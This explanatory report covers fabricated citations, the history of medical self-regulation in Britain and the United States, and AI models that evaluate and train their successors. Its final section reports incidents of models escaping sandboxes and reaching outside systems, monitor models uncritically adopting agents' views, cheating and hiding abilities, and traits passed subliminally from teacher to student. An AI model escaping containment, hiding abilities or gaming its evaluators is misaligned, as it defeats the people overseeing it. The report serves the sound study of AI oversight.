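*Post retraction citations in context* examines individual cases, including a 2010 paper in *Cell* on how the body produces β-amyloid. The journal retracted the paper in 2014 because of irregular graphs and images, but the study found that 33 citations of it from 2015 and 2016 were mostly positive. Some of the citing authors may have finished writing before the retraction. The retraction notice may have reassured others, because the original researchers said in it that they still believed their conclusions.

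### References to papers that do not exist

AI models have added a new kind of error, the reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that a dental journal cited a paper attributed to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. Cabanac received a notice of the citation but did not recognise the reference. Its title only resembled that of a real manuscript from 2021.

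Two large audits suggest that invented references are spreading quickly, but their estimates of the rate differ. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the audit can't prove that AI invented all of these references. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

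Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from journal articles and preprints (papers posted online before journal review). Some titles were impossible to find even before AI writing tools became common, for example because of typing errors, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimated that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone. Their rate for biomedical journal articles in August 2025 works out to about one invented reference per seven papers.

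This is far more than Topaz's team found, and the difference in methods explains at least part of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references with a standard identification number, so it would have missed invented references without one. Zhao and colleagues included references without a number, but some of the missing titles may be missing for reasons other than invention. Both audits found a steep rise from about the middle of 2024.

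The usual checks caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of them got past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server, although the moderators do not set out to check references. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, where 85.3% of those references remained after review and editing. Specialists in the technology make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at leading natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from a single conference in late 2025.

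Newer models invent fewer references, but they still invent some. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of responses overall, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. Models that can search the web may do better.

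An invented reference starts a citation chain only when other authors copy it, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Fifty of the 69 passages contained an invented reference in print, but the models almost never reproduced it and made up a different one instead. The larger audit by Zhao and colleagues could not have measured the copying well, because it accepted a title as genuine if several papers cited it, so a widely copied invention would have passed.

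Software can catch most invented references by looking them up in a database. Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher quoted by Price (2026), sees a "bigger and more important problem" in AI citing real papers in an inaccurate, biased or incomplete way. A database search would have found nothing wrong with the citations in Greenberg's network, because the papers existed.

Zhao and colleagues found suggestive evidence that AI models favour authors who are already prominent. In papers with invented references, the genuine references favoured such authors more than those in similar papers did. This may partly reflect the habits of people who rely on AI. But if models do steer many authors towards the same well-known work, contrary results like the six papers on β-amyloid will become even easier to overlook.

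## Doctors licensing and disciplining doctors

In Britain and the United States, nobody may practise medicine without a licence, and doctors have a large say in who gets one. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026), Britain's regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), sets standards for doctors, approves their training and the assessments they must pass, keeps the register of qualified doctors, and acts against those who seriously depart from its standards.

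Doctors do much of this work. Senior hospital doctors, called consultants, teach trainees on the wards and report on their progress. The royal colleges, which are specialists' professional bodies, set and mark the examinations in each specialty. A trainee who passes may later become a trainer, an examiner or a member of a panel that hears complaints. Trainers can pass on bad habits as well as good ones, as did the breast surgeons who expected trainees to master an unnecessarily large operation.

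For most of the twentieth century, the General Medical Council (GMC) checked doctors when they qualified and then left them alone unless somebody complained or a court convicted them. Doctors also came to control the council. In 1970 many of them refused to pay a new annual fee because they had so little say in how the GMC was run. Parliament gave doctors' elected representatives a majority in 1978. By the late 1990s, doctors elected 54 of the council's 104 members, and only 25 members came from outside the profession.

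### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died after heart surgery much more often than babies elsewhere in England. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, a law professor, published the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* in July 2001. It estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. Bristol's death rate was probably double that of other units. The health secretary told Parliament that the severity of the cases did not explain the difference, and that death rates had fallen in the rest of the country but not at Bristol (Hansard 2001).

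The doctors at Bristol recorded deaths, met to discuss them, and sent annual returns to a national register, which sent back national averages. But they had "no one to satisfy but themselves" that the service was good enough. Nobody was monitoring its quality. The committee that had designated Bristol as a specialist centre thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing so, while the college thought the committee or the hospital was.

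The unit's doctors rejected outside criticism as early as 1987. The BRI Inquiry quoted a letter in which four of them complained of "a campaign of vilification" and said their results were at least equal to those of other units. One of the four later told the inquiry this was "a partial overstatement". The doctors believed they were still on a learning curve, and some blamed the poor results on unusually sick patients.

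Such explanations are hard to refute at first, because a good unit can have a bad year by chance. Suppose that 12% of babies die after these operations nationally, and that a unit operates on 40 babies a year. A typical unit would expect about five deaths a year, but would have ten or more in about one year out of 57. If the country has a dozen such units, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one of them has ten or more deaths in a given year. Over four years, however, the chance that a typical unit would have 38 or more deaths, twice the expected number, is less than one in 10,000. The inquiry's experts found that Bristol's death rate was roughly double the rate elsewhere in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994.

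Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988, noticed how many babies were dying. He collected figures and by 1991 was warning senior people. The hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, who was also a doctor, had made it known that staff should not bring him problems to solve. Others had heard rumours. John Farndon, a professor of surgery, told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry that in hospitals "one hears of some anxieties, general anxieties" about certain departments, but he could not recall when he had first heard them about this one.

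In January 1995 the unit's doctors met to discuss whether to perform a complex operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Bolsin opposed it, and an official at the Department of Health had advised against it. The surgeon went ahead, and Joshua died. The hospital then asked two outside specialists to review the unit, and a new surgeon took over the children's operations that year. Paul Aylin and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2004 that the death rate among babies operated on at Bristol fell from 29% in the early 1990s to 3% around 2000, while the national rate fell from 12% to 4%, so Bristol could evidently have done much better.

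The GMC acted after parents complained. In 1998 it found Roylance and the surgeons James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana guilty of serious professional misconduct over the deaths of 29 babies, and struck off Wisheart and Roylance, as The Independent reported. It barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. By then Bolsin had moved to Australia.

The inquiry described a "club culture" with too much power in a few hands, but it did not accuse the doctors of wilfully harming anyone. It called them dedicated people, some of whom lacked insight. They had a reason to protect one another, but they also seem to have believed their own explanations and so failed to see the problem. Comparing death rates helps with both problems. Someone with no surgical training can see that a unit's death rate is twice that of others, although adjusting fairly for how sick the patients were takes expertise.

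British heart surgeons began to publish such comparisons. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 bypass operations by 30 surgeons in north-west England and reported in 2007 that deaths had fallen from 2.4% to 1.8% over eight years, although the patients' expected risk had risen. They found no sign that surgeons were turning away high-risk patients to protect their figures, as critics had feared. Surgeons supplied the risk information themselves, so part of the rise in expected risk may reflect more thorough recording, but the number of deaths is hard to falsify.

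### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed patients by injecting them with diamorphine, the medical name for heroin. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. A public inquiry led by the judge Dame Janet Smith later estimated that he had killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998.

Other doctors had signed off many of these deaths. A cremation required a second doctor to confirm the cause of death, but that doctor usually relied on what Shipman said and wrote, so the second signature added almost no independent evidence.

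Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice whose partners countersigned many of Shipman's cremation forms, noticed that his patients were dying at an unusually high rate. In March 1998 she told the coroner, who called in the police. The detectives did not discover that Shipman had a criminal record, and they closed the case within weeks. Shipman then killed three more people. The last was Kathleen Grundy, whose daughter, a solicitor, recognised that a will leaving everything to Shipman was forged. The police exhumed Grundy's body and found diamorphine in it.

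The inquiry acknowledged that the GMC had no information that could have exposed Shipman's murders, according to 4NI's *Shipman Inquiry recommends changes to GMC* (2004). The GMC did know that a court had convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed a drug addiction, and it closed that case with a warning letter. Striking him off would have prevented most of the killings, but only by luck, because nothing about the addiction suggested murder.

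The inquiry's criticism of the GMC rests on much wider evidence. The Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005) notes that Smith's team examined how the GMC had handled cases over 23 years. The Independent reported Smith's conclusion that the GMC had not succeeded in protecting patients and had "to a very significant degree, acted in the interests of doctors". The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* quoted Smith's view that a "culture of unwillingness to report doctors" still existed. Even *Building on the GMC's achievements*, a *BMJ* article that defended the regulator's record, listed as one of the lessons that some professionals were reluctant to admit that a doctor might be putting patients seriously at risk.

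The inquiry also called for monitoring the death rates of doctors' patients. The statistician David Spiegelhalter later calculated that a simple monitoring system would have raised an alarm about Shipman in the mid-1980s, which might have saved well over 100 lives. But such a system would also raise false alarms. England had roughly 30,000 family doctors, so a test that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 would have put about 30 innocent doctors under suspicion. When researchers tried out a monitoring system, it flagged a doctor with a death rate even higher than Shipman's. This doctor worked in a town full of retired people and cared for many of them so that they could die at home instead of in hospital. An unusual death rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a doctor but isn't enough to prove wrongdoing.

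### How Parliament changed the GMC

The two scandals cost doctors their control of the GMC. Most of the changes came between 2002 and 2016.

| | Late 1990s | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 104 members: 54 elected by doctors, 25 lay | 12 members, all appointed, 6 lay |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Disciplinary hearings | Committees of the council | Separately run tribunal service |
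| Routine checks on practising doctors | None | Every five years |
| Appeals against lenient decisions | None | By the GMC or an overseer |

A council member who depends on doctors' votes has a reason to be lenient with doctors, so replacing elections with appointments removed a conflict of interest. The council had 24 appointed members from 2009, half of them lay, and has had 12 since 2013.

In 2008 the standard of proof was lowered to the balance of probabilities. If a patient accuses a doctor of assault and the panel thinks the accusation is 80% likely to be true, it now finds the case proved, whereas before it had to let the doctor go on practising. Many doctors objected that nobody should lose a career on a balance of probabilities. Their objection has some force, since a panel that is on average 80% sure will be wrong about one doctor in five. But in the same cases, the old rule would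 on average have let four offenders go on practising for every innocent doctor it protected.

In 2008, Parliament also passed a law for an independent body to judge cases instead of the GMC. A new government scrapped that body to save money in 2010, before it had heard any cases. The GMC set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service in 2012 instead. The service makes its own decisions, and a later law strengthened its separation from the GMC's investigators, but it is still a committee of the GMC.

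The overseer is the Professional Standards Authority, which began work under another name after Bristol. It reviews the performance of ten health and care regulators, and it can ask a court to overturn a disciplinary decision that is too lenient to protect the public. Since January 2016 the GMC has also been able to appeal against its own tribunals' decisions. By March 2026 it had appealed in the cases of 60 doctors, about six a year, according to the Department of Health and Social Care.

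One of those appeals made many doctors think that the GMC had become too harsh. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee children's doctor, made serious mistakes on an understaffed ward in 2011, and a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. A jury convicted Bawa-Garba of manslaughter. A tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year, but the GMC persuaded the High Court to strike the doctor off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August 2018. An official review that year recommended abolishing the GMC's right of appeal, partly because doctors who fear their regulator may keep quiet about their mistakes. This concern went beyond doctors' self-interest, because silence had proved dangerous at Bristol.

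Doctors still tolerated bad colleagues under the new council. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the West Midlands, performed needless operations on some patients and incomplete mastectomies on others. Colleagues raised concerns from 2003, but his hospital did not stop the surgery until 2011. An inquiry in 2020 found failures at almost every level of the health system. The GMC still depended largely on hospitals and patients to report dangerous doctors, and its lay members could not act on cases that never reached them.

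Lay members reduce a disciplinary panel's conflict of interest because they have no medical career to protect. But when the panel has to decide whether an operation was competent, they rely on expert witnesses, who are doctors. If the whole profession believes in a useless treatment, those witnesses will tell them it is good practice.

### Checks every five years

Kennedy's inquiry had pointed out that hospital consultants had virtually a job for life, but nobody required them to keep their skills up to date. The GMC was by then planning a regular check called revalidation. Its first plan relied heavily on annual appraisals, conversations about a doctor's development that were not designed to detect bad doctors. The Shipman Inquiry criticised the plan in what The Independent called a "forensic demolition", and the government postponed it.

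Revalidation finally started in December 2012. A doctor has an appraisal every year, usually with another doctor, and brings evidence such as training records, complaints, and feedback from patients and colleagues. Every five years the General Medical Council (GMC) decides whether to renew the doctor's licence, after a senior doctor, typically the medical director of the doctor's employer, recommends renewing it or postponing the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part.

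This process is closer to insider certification than to an outside check. Doctors collect much of the evidence about themselves, other doctors assess it, and their employer may be short-staffed and reluctant to lose them. Shipman was popular with patients and kept his paperwork in order, so he might well have passed.

The GMC commissioned a group of universities to evaluate revalidation. They surveyed more than 26,000 doctors and published their final report in 2018. Far more doctors were having regular appraisals than before revalidation, but fewer than half said that their latest appraisal had led them to change anything about their work, and many doubted that revalidation made patients safer. Doctors may be poor judges of its effect on safety, since they bear the burden and may not notice the colleagues it deters, but nobody has convincingly shown that patients do better because of it.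 The whole country adopted revalidation within a few years, which left no good comparison group.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Before the launch, the government estimated that revalidation would cost nearly £1 billion over ten years in England, including the value of doctors' time. Nils Gutacker and colleagues reported in 2019 that hospital doctors became more likely to stop practising in the National Health Service once they had to revalidate. Those who left may have included bad doctors avoiding scrutiny and good doctors near retirement who did not want to fill in the forms. When appraisals resumed after a pandemic pause, a new format required only about half an hour of preparation, an implicit admission that much of the earlier paperwork had not been worth the effort.

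### American boards and the teeth-whitening case

The United States leaves licensing to the states, which set up a separate board for each profession. Nearly 30 million Americans, about one worker in five, need a licence to do their jobs, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, examined some 1,800 boards in an earlier study and found that state laws required 85% of them to be made up mostly of licensed members of the profession.

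Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2003, people without dental licences began whitening teeth in shopping malls and salons for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. State law did not mention teeth whitening, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop. It warned in many of them that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the whiteners left the market.

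The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the board of illegally shutting out rivals. The board replied that it was a state agency and that competition law does not apply to the acts of a state. In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself. Kennedy reasoned that professionals' ethical standards can blend with their wish to avoid competition in ways that even they find hard to detect, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

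Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was plainly part of the state, because the legislature had created it and given it power. He added that states had let doctors and dentists regulate their own professions for over a century, and that courts would now struggle to decide how many practitioners were enough to "control" a board. The majority answered that a state could keep practitioners on its boards if it supervised them.

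The ruling gives boards a reason to be careful about excluding outsiders, but hardly any reason to discipline their own members. A teeth whitener who loses a business can complain of a breach of competition law, but a patient whose surgeon keeps a licence after repeated mistakes usually cannot, because leniency does not shut anybody out of the market.

### Strict with outsiders, lenient with members

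For her 2025 book, *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School. She found that boards kept people out of professions for weak reasons while letting dangerous members stay.

*Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (Minding the Campus, 2025), a review of the book, describes medical boards that failed to discipline doctors who overprescribed opioids and let others with histories of sexual misconduct return to practice. It also describes cases in other trades. Tennessee fined a hair braider thousands of dollars for employing unlicensed braiders, although the state lacked the schools to provide the 300 hours of training the licence required. Licensed alarm installers received no penalty after repeated customer complaints, while unlicensed people faced large fines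 for helping their neighbours install shop-bought security cameras.

A shortage of money explains part of this. According to the publisher's summary of Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket*, boards often lack the resources to investigate even when they want to punish someone. Proving that someone has no licence is also much easier than proving that a licensed person did bad work. But these reasons don't easily explain the alarm case, because the customers had already complained and the authorities found time to pursue the neighbours.

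Case studies can't show how common such decisions are, and authors naturally pick memorable ones. In 2011 Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to treat patients there. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Some hospitals may have acted for poor reasons, but the doctors on hospital committees are also judging members of their own profession, so it is striking that the boards so often did less than the hospitals.

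Many problems never reach a hospital committee or a board. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American doctors and reported in 2010 that 17% had firsthand knowledge of a colleague who was incompetent to practise. A third of those doctors had not reported the most recent case.

### Whether only practitioners can judge

The traditional defence of these boards is that outsiders cannot judge clinical work. During argument in the dental case, Justice Stephen Breyer said he would want brain surgeons, not bureaucrats, to decide who could practise brain surgery, though he later voted against the dentists.

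*Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025) points out that members of a profession decide whether a colleague's practice was dangerous, while judges and lay juries decide nearly every other kind of case in the United States. Juries also hear medical negligence claims, with help from expert witnesses. Experts therefore need to be involved somewhere in the process, but they don't need to have the final vote.

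Some decisions also need more medical expertise than others. Only surgeons can write a sensible examination in surgery, but whether a doctor molested a patient or sold prescriptions is a question of fact that lay people can answer as well as any surgeon. The need for expertise is therefore a much better defence of self-regulation in admitting new doctors than in handling many of the complaints against existing ones.

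Some evidence suggests that medical examinations measure skills that matter in practice. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors for up to 12 years after a national test of clinical skills. Those who had communicated poorly with patients in the test later received more complaints to the medical regulators. Patients made most of those complaints, and they did not know the doctors' scores.

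It is less clear that stricter licensing improves quality. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies, and only two found that it did. In a study published in 2000, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle used US Air Force dentists' examinations of new recruits, over which state licensing boards had no influence. Recruits from states with strict licensing had no healthier teeth than others, but dentists in those states charged more.

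But these studies mostly compare strict rules with looser ones, rather than with no rules at all. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Many midwives had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could improve care. The studies are compatible if the first requirements screen out the most dangerous practitioners and later ones mainly keep out competitors.

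### Changes up to December 2026

Britain is preparing to reduce doctors' formal role in the General Medical Council (GMC) further. In March 2026 the government published a draft order to replace the Medical Act of 1983. A board of up to 14 people would run the GMC. The law would no longer require any of them to be doctors, although the government thinks it extremely likely that some would be. Doctors could fill at most half the places on the committee that runs the tribunals. The order would also remove a rule that normally stops the GMC from investigating allegations more than five years old.

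The order would also let the GMC change its rules without the approval of the Privy Council, through which ministers act. Its case examiners, who decide cases on paper, could remove a doctor from the register without a hearing if the doctor agreed or failed to respond. This would be faster, but fewer cases would reach a public hearing, where patients and journalists can see the evidence. To compensate, the order would let the Professional Standards Authority demand documents from the GMC and ask it to reconsider case examiners' decisions. The GMC would keep the right of appeal that the 2018 review recommended abolishing. The government changed its position after Lord Mann's review of racism in health care, which followed several disputed cases of alleged antisemitism by doctors.

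The General Medical Council (2026) supported replacing the 1983 Act, which it called complex and inflexible. But on 3 December 2026 the government opened another consultation, on a revised draft (Department of Health and Social Care, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework*, 2026). The consultation includes specific questions about oversight of the GMC's disciplinary decisions and runs until 11 February 2027, so none of these changes is law yet.

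The United States has no single medical regulator to reform, and most of the recent changes there concern entry to the profession. Since 2023 more than a dozen states have passed laws that allow some doctors who trained abroad to get a licence without repeating their hospital training in America. Tennessee, where Allensworth watched many board meetings, was the first. Under these laws, the same boards still handle complaints about doctors.

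## AI models that test and train their successors

Doctors who examine trainees usually qualified years earlier, often at another hospital. An AI model that tests its successor may be only a few months older, and the same company built both, probably using much of the same training data.

### What models do and what people still decide

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, that staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the code for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own tests, but did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. The model was helping to maintain the tests used to evaluate it, which goes a step further than one generation checking the next.

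Models also look for weaknesses and propose fixes. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system in which Claude searches for prompts that get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models and then designs better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released Opus 4.8 on tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers cautioned that they had measured only those ten.

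OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarised the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the sealed systems in which the company trains new ones. Software monitors everything the models do there, because training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Before staff can use a new model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests it, partly by replaying records of earlier programming jobs.

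A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. But people are slow compared with the systems they supervise. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. An automated monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, instead of leaving that decision to a person.

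OpenAI concedes in the same document that research does not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for a structured safety document before a developer continues any major training run that rewards a model for success. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of such documents in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out three kinds of evidence that such a document could include: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

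Both companies expect to delegate more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described the aim as "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer" (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that AI already speeds up parts of the research on new models but does not yet drive it alone, and should not until this is safe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% (cited in Lermen, 2026). Executives have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, but Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

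When a person has the final say over an AI's audit, their approval can become a formality. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for faults in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI. The help raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Safety staff at a developer may be more sceptical than these volunteers, but they also have far more to read.

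### How well models find misbehaviour

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, the outside evaluator, had about 1,300 transcripts to investigate, some millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and used AI agents for much of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it used for this, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. OpenAI developed both the agent and the reviewer, but a reviewer from another company might have been just as credulous, so this is not evidence that models favour those from the same developer.

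Hall and Thompson then tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on older transcripts that people had labelled. When they allowed the models to flag 5% of innocent transcripts by mistake, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and around 80% of cases of a model hiding its abilities.

This is good performance, but less useful than it sounds when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a developer has 141,000 transcripts, about as many as Anthropic searched for break-ins, and one in 1,000 contains cheating. A model judge that catches every case will flag those 141 transcripts and about 7,000 that contain no cheating, so only one in every 50 or so flags that staff check will be a real case. If they adjust the judge to flag fewer transcripts, it will miss some cheating. Hall and Thompson concluded that such judges are very useful for estimating how common a problem is,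 but not reliable enough when a developer has to catch nearly every instance. They have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

### How often models share mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most answers simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Shashwat Goel and colleagues dealt with this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In simplified form, their measure of similarity is

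(actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two models of the given accuracy would reach if their errors were independent.

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 81.3% of the questions: both would be right on 81% and pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%. If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.73. If they also pick the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, they are both wrong on 7.5% of the questions instead of 1%. The second model then misses three-quarters of the questions the first misses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 in the two-reviewer calculation.

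Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of many others. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the answers. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. In another experiment, a weaker model labelled the training data for a stronger one, and the stronger model improved more when the two had different strengths.

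Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A developer that uses a competitor's model as a judge therefore can't assume that the judge's mistakes will be independent of its own model's mistakes.

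The 60% figure can't be used directly in the two-reviewer calculation, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the pattern. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, accurate models will all give that answer and appear to share an error. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from judging whether a new model is safe. The direction of the results is still worrying, because developers are likely to use their most capable models for the most important checks.

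### Judges that favour their own pupils

A model can also both teach and examine the same student. Dawei Li and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same prompts, and trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. The researchers compared how often a student won when its own teacher was the judge with its average win rate across both teachers in a pair.

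For one of the smaller models, GPT-4o and Gemini, acting as judges, each raised the win rate of the student it had taught by about 24% on average. The effect was about 16% for Gemini and Llama and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is common but not universal. Both judges saw the same answers, so the quality of the students' work can't explain the difference.

The bias depended on how closely the judge and teacher were related. It fell to about 9% when the judge was a different but closely related model, and to about 3% when it was a more distant member of the same family. Unlike the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found, this bias should shrink a good deal if a developer uses a judge from another company. It is easy to overlook, however, because the judge is linked to the student through the training data. Skye and Eam had one GPT model write safety training examples for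 Gemma, a Google model, and another GPT model grade the result, so the judge came from the same company as the teacher but not the student.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six companies for biases typical of each developer. The models filled blanks in short passages by choosing among options that revealed more or less of some tendency, such as flattering the user. The study ranked the five companies with complete results on each of 14 tendencies that count as faults. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.527 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Anthropic's models usually showed the least of each fault and Meta's the most. The companies had no consistent order on questions of political or social outlook.

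This is weaker evidence than it seems that a company's models share a character. Five of the 14 tendencies are forms of flattery or deference, and another is counted twice, the second time with its scale reversed, so the rankings were bound to agree to some extent. Models from the same company also differed from one another about as much as the companies did, and a single small model accounted for much of Meta's poor result. The study measured tendencies and did not test whether a judge missed faults. It does give a reason to be cautious about the popular remedy of mixing different models. Bosnjakovic cites an experiment in which a chain of two different models still amplified bias, at a rate between those of chains built from either model alone.

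### What a successor can inherit

A developer can screen the training data that a model writes, for example by deleting anything hostile or deceptive. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this may not be enough. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

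A more serious trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

The explanation is mathematical. Suppose a small change d in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference in small steps, its parameters first move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction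 and the teacher's change is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the examples have nothing to do with the trait.

The argument requires that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the experiments support this. Traits generally did not pass between models with different starting points. They did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point even though OpenAI released them almost a year apart. The danger is therefore limited to models that share a starting point, but these can include successive generations of a company's models. A developer that trains its next model from scratch avoids this route, though the new model can still learn bad habits that are visible in the data.

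A successor can also inherit written instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that revises its own instructions. Researchers planted tasks involving websites with unverified security certificates, and the system added a permanent instruction to skip the security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of revision using clean tasks.

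Models do not always inherit their predecessors' faults, because developers also train faults out. Bosnjakovic found that within four companies, newer models flattered users less than older ones. But none of these studies follows a developer's real models through a long series of releases, each tested and partly trained by the one before. The experiments cover either a single step between teacher and student or successive versions of one system's instructions. Pu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that found only limited evidence of repairs lasting across successive systems. It is therefore unknown whether errors build up, fade or stay constant over many real generations.

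### Research that comes with a score

If a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one, developers need training methods that get good results from a flawed teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents and scored each method by the share of the performance gap it closed. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as a model trained on correct answers.

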